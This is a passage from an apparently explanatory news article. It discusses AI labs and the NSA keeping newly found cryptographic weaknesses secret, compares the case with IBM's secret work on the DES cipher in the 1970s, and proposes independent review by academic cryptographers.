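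Independent researchers cannot test the labs' assurance that there is no immediate threat, because they don't know which algorithms are weak or how weak they are. They have to trust the labs and the NSA, which both have their own interests. The labs want to look both powerful and responsible. The NSA protects American networks but also reads foreign messages, and a weakness known only to it and a few companies could help it do that. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield" making the decisions at the NSA. There is no evidence that the agency has used these weaknesses, but outsiders would be unlikely to find any if it had.

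A similar arrangement in the 1970s had both effects. IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers while designing what became the US Data Encryption Standard. After talks with the NSA, IBM made the standard resistant to the attack and kept the method secret. This protected users for more than a decade. But outside cryptographers, who did not know the reasons for the design, suspected the NSA had planted a weakness. They had reason for distrust, although they were wrong, because the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by brute force. Academics rediscovered the attack around 1990, and IBM confirmed the story in 1994.

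The secret is unlikely to last that long this time. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that other labs with strong enough models will find them too. Soghoian made the same point about the proposed rules: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Secrecy can still be worthwhile if it lasts until most of the important systems have changed, so it is most useful when the government tells people early that they need to change them quickly.

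Britain's cybersecurity agency provided a partial outside check. After a US briefing, it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and it also saw no immediate threat. This is better than relying on the labs and the NSA alone, but the agency is part of an intelligence service that works closely with the NSA. A panel of academic cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence and publish its conclusions without revealing the methods. Briefing the panel would add some risk of a leak, but the labs and the government have already briefed other companies.
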